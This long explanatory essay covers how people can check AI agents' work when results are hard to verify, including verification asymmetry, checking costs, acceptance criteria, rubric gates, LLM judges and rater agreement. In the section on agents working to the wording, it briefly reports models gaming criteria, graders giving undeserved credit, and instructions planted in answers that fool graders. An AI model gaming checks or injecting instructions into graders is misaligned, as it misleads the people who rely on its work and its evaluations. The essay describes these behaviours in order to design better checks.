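# Delegating work to AI when the results are hard to check

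## Why some delegated work is hard to check

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and returns a result. Whoever delegates the task (the delegator) is still responsible for the result, and so has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Often this takes only a minute, because the delegator can run the tests, check the totals, or open the link. But people also delegate judgment calls, strategy recommendations, forecasts, prose, and searches that may find nothing, and these results can take as long to judge as to produce.

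Suppose an agent returns three things: a list of 5,000 customers sorted by postcode, a recommendation that the company enter the Polish market, and a report that nobody has ever studied a certain drug interaction. A short script can check the list in under a second by comparing each entry with the one above it and confirming that the entries are the same 5,000 as before. The person running it doesn't need to know how the agent sorted them. To check the recommendation, someone would have to rebuild the estimates of demand and cost, guess how competitors will react, and ask how much risk the owners can bear. They would then know whether the advice was reasonable, but they would have to wait years to learn whether it was right, and would never learn if the company stayed out of Poland. The report on the drug interaction is harder to confirm than to refute. A single overlooked study would refute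 it, and anyone could confirm in minutes that the study exists, but confirming the report would mean repeating the agent's search and then looking everywhere else such a study might be.

Work is hard to check when finding out whether the result is good enough takes about as much time, money and expertise as doing the work, when the evidence comes too late, or when people share no standard for judging it.

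### Where the cost comes from

Sometimes checking means repeating the work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the only way to check the sum is to add them again. Checking someone else's data-processing code can be like this too. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds the examples of translation and of using a language model to extract one number from a badly formatted table in each of a million PDFs. To check any one answer, a person must open the PDF, find the table and read the number. A common remedy is to have a second model grade the first, but the essay calls this circular, because if verifying is nearly as hard as solving, it is unclear why the second model deserves more trust. Sampling can't help with a single market-entry recommendation, but it does help with the PDFs. Someone who opens 300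 of them at random and finds every number right can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

Other results can be checked only after the delegator has had to decide whether to accept them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, as Wei notes, but learning whether it does people good would take years. A strategy memo is easier to judge after six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. That helps the delegator decide whether to use the same agent again, but they had to accept or reject the memo in the first week. Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell whose work caused it. The discussion under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) includes a case in which a hundred workers build one product that fails if any part fails. When the product fails, the worker who built the backup connector cannot tell whether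 the connector was at fault, because finding the broken part would be a large project of its own.

When people share no standard for judging a piece of work, spending more time on it may not settle whether it is good. Two editors can read the same article in ten minutes and disagree about its quality, and they may still disagree after a day. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on how to test AI systems on realistic jobs, calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate. It separates tasks with an unclear goal from tasks with a clear goal that is hard to confirm has been met. Wentworth's example of an unclear goal is finding the best refrigerator for him. He cannot write down a test for it, since neither what he says he wants nor what he buys matches what he values in the long run. A reply under his essay pointed out that computing power is irrelevant here because nobody has specified a problem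 yet.

The report on the drug interaction belongs to a different group because it makes a claim about what a search did not find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a short note on a mathematics blog, explains the difficulty for equations and optimisation problems. Finding a solution proves that one exists, but it is hard to know when a search has been thorough enough to conclude that there is none. Mathematicians can sometimes provide a certificate of infeasibility, a compact proof of impossibility that a reader can check quickly, but literature searches have no equivalent.

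How hard work is to check also depends on who checks it. A contract lawyer may need twenty minutes to see that a memo misreads a clause, while the manager who commissioned it might never notice. If experts are all wrong in the same direction, adding more reviewers would not help much. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the word "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that if AI agents are used to do AI safety research, their work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. This is a prediction based on argument, not a measured error rate.

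### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people who are optimistic about delegation start from the thought that checking is usually the easier half. Wei's essay is a careful version. Solving a sudoku takes a long time and checking the filled grid is trivial; a team needs years to build a site like Instagram, and any layperson can see quickly whether it works. He calls this asymmetry of verification and lists five properties that make a task easy to verify for the purpose of training AI:

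- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
- speed: a check takes seconds
- scale: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the check tracks real quality closely
- continuous reward: solutions to one problem can be ranked, beyond pass or fail

From these he draws what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Scale and ranking are less useful to someone delegating a single job, but the other three properties still matter. The sorted list has all three, and the market-entry recommendation has none. The drug-interaction report has objective truth, because the study either exists or doesn't, but it is slow to check.

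If the law holds, agents improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, so delegators should expect less of them on tasks that are hard to check. The law is a plausible rule of thumb, and Wei supports it mainly by noting that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, nearly all of which were easy to verify. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cautions that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of models' current abilities as because of the task itself. Wei also treats verifiability as something that can change. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare the checker from reading the code. But someone has to prepare them, and that work counts towards the effort of verification.

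In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He argues that people who believe it are often thinking of a famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts think that some of these problems are hard to solve. But that supports the claim only for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, which anyone can do, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

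The first replies gave everyday counterexamples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the fraudster's effort, and users can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth answered that these cases are a biased sample, because problems that are easy to check are the easiest to outsource and so make up most of anyone's experience of outsourcing. He added that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every flaw. If missing a flaw meant death, hardly anyone would claim to be a competent reviewer. His critic replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

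Other commenters argued that whoever produces the work should make it easy to check. A delegator who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does, or for a proof along with the program. The same advice applies to agents, which can supply sources and intermediate figures on request. But a commenter on Wentworth's later essay pointed out that the risky results are those the checker has misread but feels sure about. Work that confuses the checker is fairly safe, because the checker rejects it or asks questions.

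It is very hard to establish that a piece of software has no security holes, but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, because somebody can demonstrate the attack. One participant in the discussion was optimistic for this reason, since other AI systems can look for the holes. Another asked what happens when those systems stop finding any. The delegator then has a claim that no holes remain, which is no easier to check than the drug-interaction report.

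In the 2024 essay, Wentworth extended his argument to shopping. He says that if he picks a random object in his house and researches it properly, it usually turns out to have flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. One reply was that this shows only that verification is not easy, while the disputed claim is that it is easier than generation. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults is still far better off than someone who tries to build one.

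That reply is right about effort, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's worry. Whether delegation saves time depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. How much bad work gets through depends on the share of errors that a practical check finds. The refrigerator buyer may save a lot of effort and still miss many of the defects.

### The arithmetic of a check

Take a task that a person does in 10 hours and that an agent gets right 80% of the time. The delegator checks every result and, on finding an error, does the whole task again by hand. Assume that redone work is correct, that the check never condemns a good result, and that the agent's own running cost is negligible. Write *T* for the hours the task takes by hand, *p* for the agent's success rate, *c* for the hours a check takes and *d* for the share of errors it finds. Then:

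expected hours = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *T*

undetected errors = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

With a 1-hour check that finds 90% of errors, the average time per result is 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.8 hours, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of results go out wrong. The table shows the same figures for different checks and for the two extremes.

| Practice | Expected hours per task | Errors that get through | Hours per error prevented |
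|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unchecked | 0 | 20% | n/a |
| 1-hour check, finds 90% | 2.8 | 2% | 15.6 |
| 8-hour check, finds 90% | 9.8 | 2% | 54.4 |
| 1-hour check, finds 30% | 1.6 | 14% | 26.7 |
| Do the task by hand | 10 | 0% (assumed) | 50 |

With the 8-hour check, delegation saves twelve minutes and lets 2% of errors through, so the delegator might as well do the work themselves. The weak check is more misleading. Delegating with it takes the least time on average of the three because it triggers so little rework. It finds errors in only 6% of results, so a delegator who trusts it will conclude that the agent is right 94% of the time.

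Checking looks less worthwhile as agents improve. If the success rate rises to 98% and the good 1-hour check stays the same, preventing each error takes about 66 hours of checking. Skipping the check may then be sensible for a weekly summary but reckless for a decision that could ruin the company.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a formal model on the same accounting but drops some of the simplifying assumptions. In this model, the person redoing the work can also get it wrong. If they succeed 95% of the time, the good 1-hour check leaves 2.9% of final results wrong instead of 2%, which is still better than the 5% the same person would get wrong working alone. The model also assumes that deeper checks take more effort, because early effort catches the obvious errors and going further requires independent recomputation, outside sources or a specialist.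 Moving from 30% of errors found to 90% can therefore take far more than three times as much effort.

The main result of one model of delegation is that an employee who is poor at spotting errors may rationally delegate work to AI without checking it at all, because the employee has to spend the hours checking while the employer bears much of the loss from a bad result. In the model, a slightly better AI system can cause such an employee to switch abruptly to delegating without checking, which can lower the value of the work to the employer.

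To show how real data could be used in the model, Huang and colleagues took one clinician's readings of 38 cases from a chest X-ray dataset, counting a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases and took an average of 172.5 units of time. The AI alone was right in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI was right in 39.5%, taking an average of 116.8 units. Under the model's formulas, these figures imply that checking took 106.7 units, about 62% of the time the clinician took alone, and caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. They present this as an illustration, not a test of the model, and the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a difference of one case out of 38.

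### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Economists have studied people in the delegator's position for half a century. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new part or only the turn of a screw.

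*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates Darby and Karni's view that the problem arises from two conditions. The seller knows more than the customer about what the job requires, and having one person both diagnose and repair is cheaper than splitting the work. An agent asked to search the literature also combines these roles, since it decides how much searching the question needs, does the searching, and reports that it was enough.

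Field evidence suggests that a customer's ability to judge a service matters a good deal. A Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) cite in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health as well as in knowledge, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. A field experiment with taxis in Athens, which Chiu and Karni describe, comes closer. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. The sellers in both studies had a motive, since they earned more from unnecessary work, but an AI agent's mistakes can go unnoticed without any such motive. The comparison therefore applies to the buyer's inability to judge the work, and only loosely to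 the seller's conduct.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer list several ways customers and regulators have coped: asking the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot, warranties, published standard times for common repairs, and rules that keep doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe. Most of these provide evidence about something close to the repair or change what the seller stands to gain, but the customer still can't judge the repair itself. Such evidence can miss what the customer cares about, as the economist Yoram Barzel illustrated with an orange in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*. Weighing the orange is easy and accurate, but the buyer wants juice and can't see the pulp through the skin.

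Some people conclude that delegators should hand over only work they can check. Those who delegate other work rely on substitute checks, which give indirect evidence of quality when nobody can easily check the result itself. Each substitute check covers something different. Delegators can write acceptance criteria before the work starts and test the result against them. They can plan checkpoints, where a person inspects intermediate work to see how the task is being done. They can also ask the agent which alternatives it rejected and consider the reasons it gives. Repeated independent runs of the same task show how much the answers vary, and a track record shows past results on tasks of the same kind.

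## Fixing acceptance criteria before the work starts

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a result must meet before the delegator will use it. Suppose the owners of the company considering Poland ask an agent whether to enter the market, and it returns twenty fluent pages in favour. If the owners haven't decided what a good answer must contain, they will tend to judge the memo by whatever it does well. Its detailed chapter on logistics starts to look like the mark of good advice, and nobody notices that the memo has no estimate of how many customers would leave their current supplier. If the owners had asked for that estimate in writing when they set the task, they would look for it and find it missing.

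Writing criteria also brings out disagreements about the goal while they are easy to settle. Two owners may both ask for "a recommendation on Poland" when one wants the money back within three years and the other wants to get there before a rival does, even at a loss. If they try to agree on a payback period first, they find out in half an hour that they want different things, rather than after reading a memo they can't use.

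Criteria reduce the influence of a good first impression but don't remove it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of two ways of grading legal work, cites research on a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the marks they give on each criterion. An owner who loved the memo may credit it with the missing estimate because of a sentence that only hints at one.

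### Writing the criteria

The owners should start from the decision the work will inform, because it determines how precise the answer has to be. Suppose they must decide whether to lease a warehouse that pays for itself at 7,000 orders a month. The memo has to establish whether orders will exceed 7,000, but it hardly matters whether they would reach 14,000 or 17,000.

Next, they separate essential conditions from desirable ones. To test a condition, they imagine a memo that fails it but is otherwise excellent, and ask whether they would send it back. They then write an example of a pass and a fail for each condition, because two people can agree on "discusses the main risk" and mean different things by it.

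| Condition | Kind | Example of a pass | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates monthly orders, including a low case | Essential | "6,000 to 15,000, based on a survey of 400 buyers" | "Demand looks strong" |
| Gives a source for every cost | Essential | A dated quote from a named haulier | "Industry estimates" |
| Gives the strongest reason against its own advice | Essential | A rival's exclusive contracts, with their effect on orders | "Every new market carries risks" |
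| Compares Poland with one other country | Desirable | The same cost lines for Czechia | A paragraph on Czech GDP |

Some evidence suggests that the examples help. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams and other legal writing, reports that rubrics (lists of separately graded criteria) raise agreement between human raters, especially when the criteria are specific to the task and come with sample answers or rater training.

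The owners also have to say who will judge each condition. The finance director can judge the costs, but someone who has sold to Polish retailers should judge the estimate of orders. A language model can draft the list of conditions, but Nagl would still have an examiner review and adopt any such draft, because it contains choices about which errors matter most and which alternative answers count as equal.

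Finally, they write down what evidence would make the answer "do not proceed", which might be a low case under 7,000 orders or a competitor whose exclusive contracts cover most of the retailers. Without this step, they could easily write criteria that only a memo in favour of entry can meet. Law examiners face the same danger. Nagl points out that giving points for the bare result penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. Criteria for the memo should require estimates, sources and arguments, and leave the conclusion open. Forecasts need narrower criteria, called resolution criteria, which specify the rule, source and date for declaring the forecast right or wrong.

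### When one condition outweighs the rest

Many rubrics turn the separate grades into one number by taking a weighted average. If each criterion has a weight *w*, and the result gets a score *s* on it between 0 and 1, then:

score = sum of (*w* × *s*) ÷ sum of *w*

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average to combine criterion-by-criterion comparisons of two answers. The flaw in such an average is that strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. A strategy memo that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is the estimate of orders on which the whole decision depends.

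Giving essential criteria more weight can keep a memo from passing when it fails one of them, but only if few criteria are essential. With a pass mark of 80%, if one of ten criteria has a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 1, a memo that fails only the heavier one scores 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and doesn't pass. But if five of the ten are essential and equally weighted, no weight is large enough, because a memo that fails one of them always loses less than a fifth of the total.

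Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use essential criteria as gates instead. They label every criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The whole result gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them (at least 0.5 but less than 1). Otherwise the weighted sum stands. For a memo with ten equally weighted criteria, the two methods compare as follows:

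| The memo meets everything, except that it | Weighted average | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| misses one additional criterion | 90% | 90% |
| misses one essential criterion | 90% | 0% |
| half meets one essential criterion | 95% | 95% |
| half meets two essential criteria | 90% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues designed the rule for training a model that answers questions about images. With three different sets of training data, their method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on checkable answers alone. That gain can't be credited to the rule alone, because the method also changes how the grader extracts and scores answers. Image questions are also very different from strategy memos, so the case for using gates on a memo rests mainly on the arithmetic.

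A grader's mistakes do more harm when the criteria are gates. If a grader wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, five gates will reject about 23% of good memos. This is a reason to use few gates and to word them so that a pass is easy to recognise. Jia and colleagues allow hard gates for conditions that a program can check, such as length and format. The owners could use a gate to require a low case with a source, and a weighted score to judge the quality of the survey behind it.

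Overlapping criteria distort the average in a different way. A rubric that asks whether the memo cites sources, uses reliable data and supports its figures may reward the same quality three times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a doctor who treats two blood markers of the same inflammation as independent evidence.

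An average also needs a rule for criteria that turn out not to apply. In an example from Nagl, question A is worth four points and determines whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who makes a defensible case that it doesn't can earn at most four points out of ten. Dividing by four instead gives full marks for a shorter piece of work. The same problem arises if a memo identifies a legal bar to selling in Poland, because it then has no reason to include a logistics plan. The owners should decide in advance how they would grade such a memo.

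### How far graders agree

In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging graders, the average of three professors' grades would have had a reliability of about 0.8.

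German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18. When 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no points scheme, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Different people graded with and without the scheme, so some of the difference may come from the graders. Graders who share criteria can still disagree considerably, because they differ in severity and interpret the same words differently. On questions of style, experts may disagree however carefully the criteria are worded.

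Graders can also agree with one another and all be wrong about quality. To test for this, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as depth, precision and completeness. For each task, 51 practising lawyers either scored answers against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better of two answers. The order produced by pooling the lawyers' choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), compared with only 0.15 for the rubric scores. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring.

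Those correlations make the difference look larger than it would be for a delegator with a single reviewer. In individual comparisons, the lawyers picked the answer from the higher level 67% of the time, and the rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time. The better answers were also usually longer. When the researchers reversed this in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because longer legal answers may really be better.

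The rubrics did badly partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. Criteria that a good memo and an excellent one both meet can't distinguish them, but acceptance criteria only need to catch inadequate memos, such as one with no estimate of orders. Choosing the better of two memos doesn't ensure that it is good enough to act on.

### Blind comparison with an expert's work

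Comparing two deliverables is more useful to a delegator when one comes from a professional they might have hired. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses this kind of comparison. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task pairs a request with a deliverable, and experts need an average of 7 hours to complete one. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their ranking. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, won or tied against the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

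Each comparison took the graders over an hour, roughly a seventh of the time needed to do the work, and the method also requires a deliverable from an expert. A company that delegates the same kind of job every week might commission a human memo to check one AI memo in fifty, though nobody would do this for every memo. The verdict would still be uncertain, since the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect. Graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's output occasionally included its own name.

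Newer models have since done the same tasks. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks them with Elo ratings from blind pairwise comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the margins of error are about 26 points, so their order is uncertain. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and under the usual Elo formula Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons against it. Because the fixed point is another model and not a human expert, the ratings don't show how often current models match a professional, so they can't update the 47.6% figure.

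### Language models as graders

Most jobs don't justify an hour of expert time, so many delegators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers still recommend human graders.

LLM judges usually do better when given criteria written for the task. Nagl describes a study of 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a bare prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. On German exams, adding both a sample solution and a grading scheme raised agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete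 agreement. However, the public-law figure comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

Good average agreement can hide serious mistakes. In a Polish study, an AI grader given the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they resemble the memo that does nine things well. Some German authors want examiners to define in advance which errors are fatal, though Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught these cases. Artificial Analysis applies such a rule in a legal benchmark built with the company Harvey. A deliverable that contains a material hallucination, meaning a significant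 fabrication, gets no credit even if it passes every criterion.

Agreement among LLM judges may also hide a real dispute. In a Thai study where the grading rules did not cover a point, 22 of 26 judges gave scores at or near the majority reading of three examiners, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A delegator who asks several models to grade a contested recommendation could mistake their agreement for proof that there was nothing to dispute.

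The quality of the criteria matters as well as the quality of the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, cites an experiment with 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length and neglected unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible at all. However, for one set of Chinese legal tasks, each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time to write. That is reasonable for a task that an agent will repeat a hundred times, but it could take more time than it saves on a single short memo.

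### Criteria that people discover late

All of this assumes that delegators know what they want before they see results. In 2024 Shankar and colleagues found that people discover their criteria only by looking at outputs, and called this criteria drift. An owner may realise only after reading the memo that it should have covered returns and refunds.

Later experiments on model-written rubrics support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues had two models choose the better of two answers, using rubrics that a model had written under different conditions. They used JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, which records the preferences of human users. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

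| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Written after seeing samples, then refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the task alone were worse than no rubric in all four cases. Writing them after seeing eight sample answers raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench then did better than it had with no rubric. The refined rubrics did best. To make them, a model split any criterion that more than two sample answers met into finer ones, and removed criteria that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's answers. A thoughtful owner writing about their own company would probably do better than a model writing without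 samples, so these figures are better evidence that samples help than of how badly the owner would do without them.

People don't state all the criteria they hold. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites a benchmark of research reports in which 39.4% of the criteria were things that users expect but never say. The survey also cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that its scores don't correlate with at all. No single rubric can therefore work for every possible task, but the owners need only a list that suits one decision.

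One response to criteria drift is to let delegators revise their criteria, provided they date the revision and apply it to every candidate. Nagl proposes that an examiner who finds a defect in the criteria while grading should write a new version, document the change and regrade every affected script. The rule is based on the examiner's duty to apply the same standard to everyone, and Nagl lists its performance across versions as untested. It should work well when there are many candidates. If the owners have memos from twelve agents and relax a condition because they like one memo, the relaxed condition also applies to the other eleven, and anyone can see which grades changed.

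The rule gives much less protection when there is only one memo. The new standard is then applied only to the memo that prompted the revision, and the owners can still talk themselves into valuing whatever that memo does well. A later reader can at least see from the date that the standard changed after the result.

A better approach is to look at some outputs before fixing the criteria. The owners could ask for a rough trial memo on a different country, see what they forgot to request, and then write the criteria for Poland. If they still find a gap later, they can ask someone who hasn't read the Polish memo whether the new condition belongs on the list. Dropping a condition that the memo fails is more suspect than adding one that it fails, because the original worry was that a persuasive memo would lower the standard. None of this helps much when users change their minds about the goal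 partway through a task.

### Agents that work to the wording

An agent given the criteria can satisfy their wording without doing what the delegator wanted. If a memo must include "three competitors, with market shares", the agent can name three firms that the company would never compete with and take their shares from an old press release.

The pressure is strongest in training, which reinforces whatever answers score well. Yu and colleagues' trained grader graded 95% of the criteria correctly on ordinary responses. But when they tested it on 1,000 deliberately flawed responses, it gave undeserved credit at a rate of 11.5% on those with no final answer and 18.0% on those designed to fool it. A model in training can learn to repeat any flaw that gets undeserved credit. An answer may also contain instructions addressed to the grader. In a study that Nagl cites, such attacks succeeded 56.9%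 of the time on average across the rubric-based graders.

Training on rubrics can still produce real improvements. With their refined rubrics, Shen and colleagues raised the reward by up to 160% for one small model and 60% for another, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier rubric methods. The models also improved on two separate benchmarks, which is stronger evidence because a higher reward could mean only that they had learned to score well with the grader. But Chen and colleagues describe how a fixed rubric stops separating good answers from better ones as the model improves, and how progress on easy criteria can hide continuing failure on hard ones.

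One defence is to withhold some criteria from the agent. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, does this with GDPval tasks. The AI system gets the task and the source files, and only the judge also gets the rubric. The system therefore can't copy the rubric's wording, but the setup doesn't measure how much better it would score if it could. Grading can still be inconsistent when the rubric is hidden. In a check of three LLM judges, any two gave the same verdict in only 72 to 77% of cases.

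Withholding criteria makes a request less clear. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the request gave them less context, and a hidden criterion is missing context. If the owners need the costs in złoty but don't say so, the mistake is theirs if the memo uses euros. Secrecy can also be unfair when people or companies compete for the work. A bidder who loses because of an unannounced condition can reasonably complain, especially if a regular supplier could have guessed it.

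Delegators can avoid most of these problems by stating every condition and withholding only how they will test it. For example, a finance director can tell the agent that every figure in a memo needs a source, without saying that they will open the sources behind the six figures that matter most to the recommendation. If the director sends the memo back and explains which figures failed, the next draft will probably get those six right, so the next check should include some others.

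## Judging AI-written prose when expert readers disagree

Suppose a museum asks an agent to write a 150-word panel to go beside a painting. A curator gives the draft 8 out of 10 and an editor gives it 4. The museum could average the scores to get 6, but whether that helps depends on why the readers disagree.

Part of the gap may be noise, meaning random day-to-day changes in a reader's score. The curator might have given the same draft a 6 on Friday. The two readers may also have different standards. If she cares most about accuracy and he cares most about rhythm, they will still disagree after ten readings. Or she may picture an audience of art students while he pictures families with small children.

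Averaging more readings reduces noise, but it doesn't settle which standard is right. If curators and editors apply different standards, the average is a compromise that depends on how many of each took part. If some readers judge a museum panel for art students and others judge it for six-year-olds, the average doesn't show how well the panel suits either audience.

Researchers can estimate the noise in ratings by asking people to rate the same thing twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Yet different people agreed only weakly about whether two responses meant the same thing (0.33 after correcting for chance), so much of their disagreement came from lasting differences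 between them. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two readers who re-scored texts for subjectivity were less consistent. They changed some scores even where they had first agreed with each other, mostly by up to 25 points. Neither study asked about quality, where noise may account for a different share of the disagreement.

Readers can use the same word but apply different standards. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared human and AI stories and said which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. Among readers who understood kitsch as bad art, 91% of those who called the human story kitschier enjoyed the AI story more, compared with 29% of those who called the AI story kitschier. Among readers who connected kitsch with fluency, the figures were 52% and 80%. An average "kitsch score" would therefore combine ratings meant as criticism with ratings meant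 as praise.

### Measuring agreement

Two editors who toss coins will agree about half the time, so raw agreement overstates how much they share. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each accept half the texts they read. By chance, they would both accept a quarter of the texts and both reject another quarter, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 65%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two readers, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for ratings on a scale.

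Kappa can be very low when nearly every verdict is the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether the points in human-written reviews of research papers were correct. Pairs of scientists agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12. Those figures put the agreement expected by chance at about 83%, roughly what two readers would reach if each approved nine items in ten. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same verdicts. If the museum's readers accept almost every panel, neither number is much use for judging how they handle the bad ones, so someone should look at those separately.

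A different formula, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average. If *r* is the reliability of a single reader and *k* is the number of readers, then:

reliability of the average = (*k* × *r*) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a single reader's reliability is 0.3, the average score from five readers has a reliability of about 0.68 (1.5 ÷ 2.2), and the average from ten has a reliability of 0.81. Literary texts can need more readers. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring creativity in short Persian literary texts, reports a reliability of 0.49 for the average creativity score from five readers. That implies a reliability of about 0.16 for a single reader, so the researchers would have needed about 21 readers to reach 0.8. Essays are easier to score consistently, and two annotators with a shared scoring scale reached an alpha of 0.755 on the overall quality of the essays in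 *ICLE++* (2026).

A reliability of 0.68 means that another five readers from the same pool would probably rank the texts similarly. But the formula treats any difference between readers as error, so the average measures only what their judgments have in common. Averaging reduces the influence of one reader's sound objection just as it reduces the influence of bad moods, but it preserves a preference for long sentences that all five readers share.

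### Four ways to consult a reader

Absolute scores are the easiest to collect but the hardest to compare. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), an early study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, 18 trained writers scored AI-written paragraphs from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers adjusted for this by measuring each score against that writer's own average and spread. That works for a writer who has scored dozens of paragraphs, but the museum has only one panel, so it can't tell whether its editor's 4 is harsh or generous.

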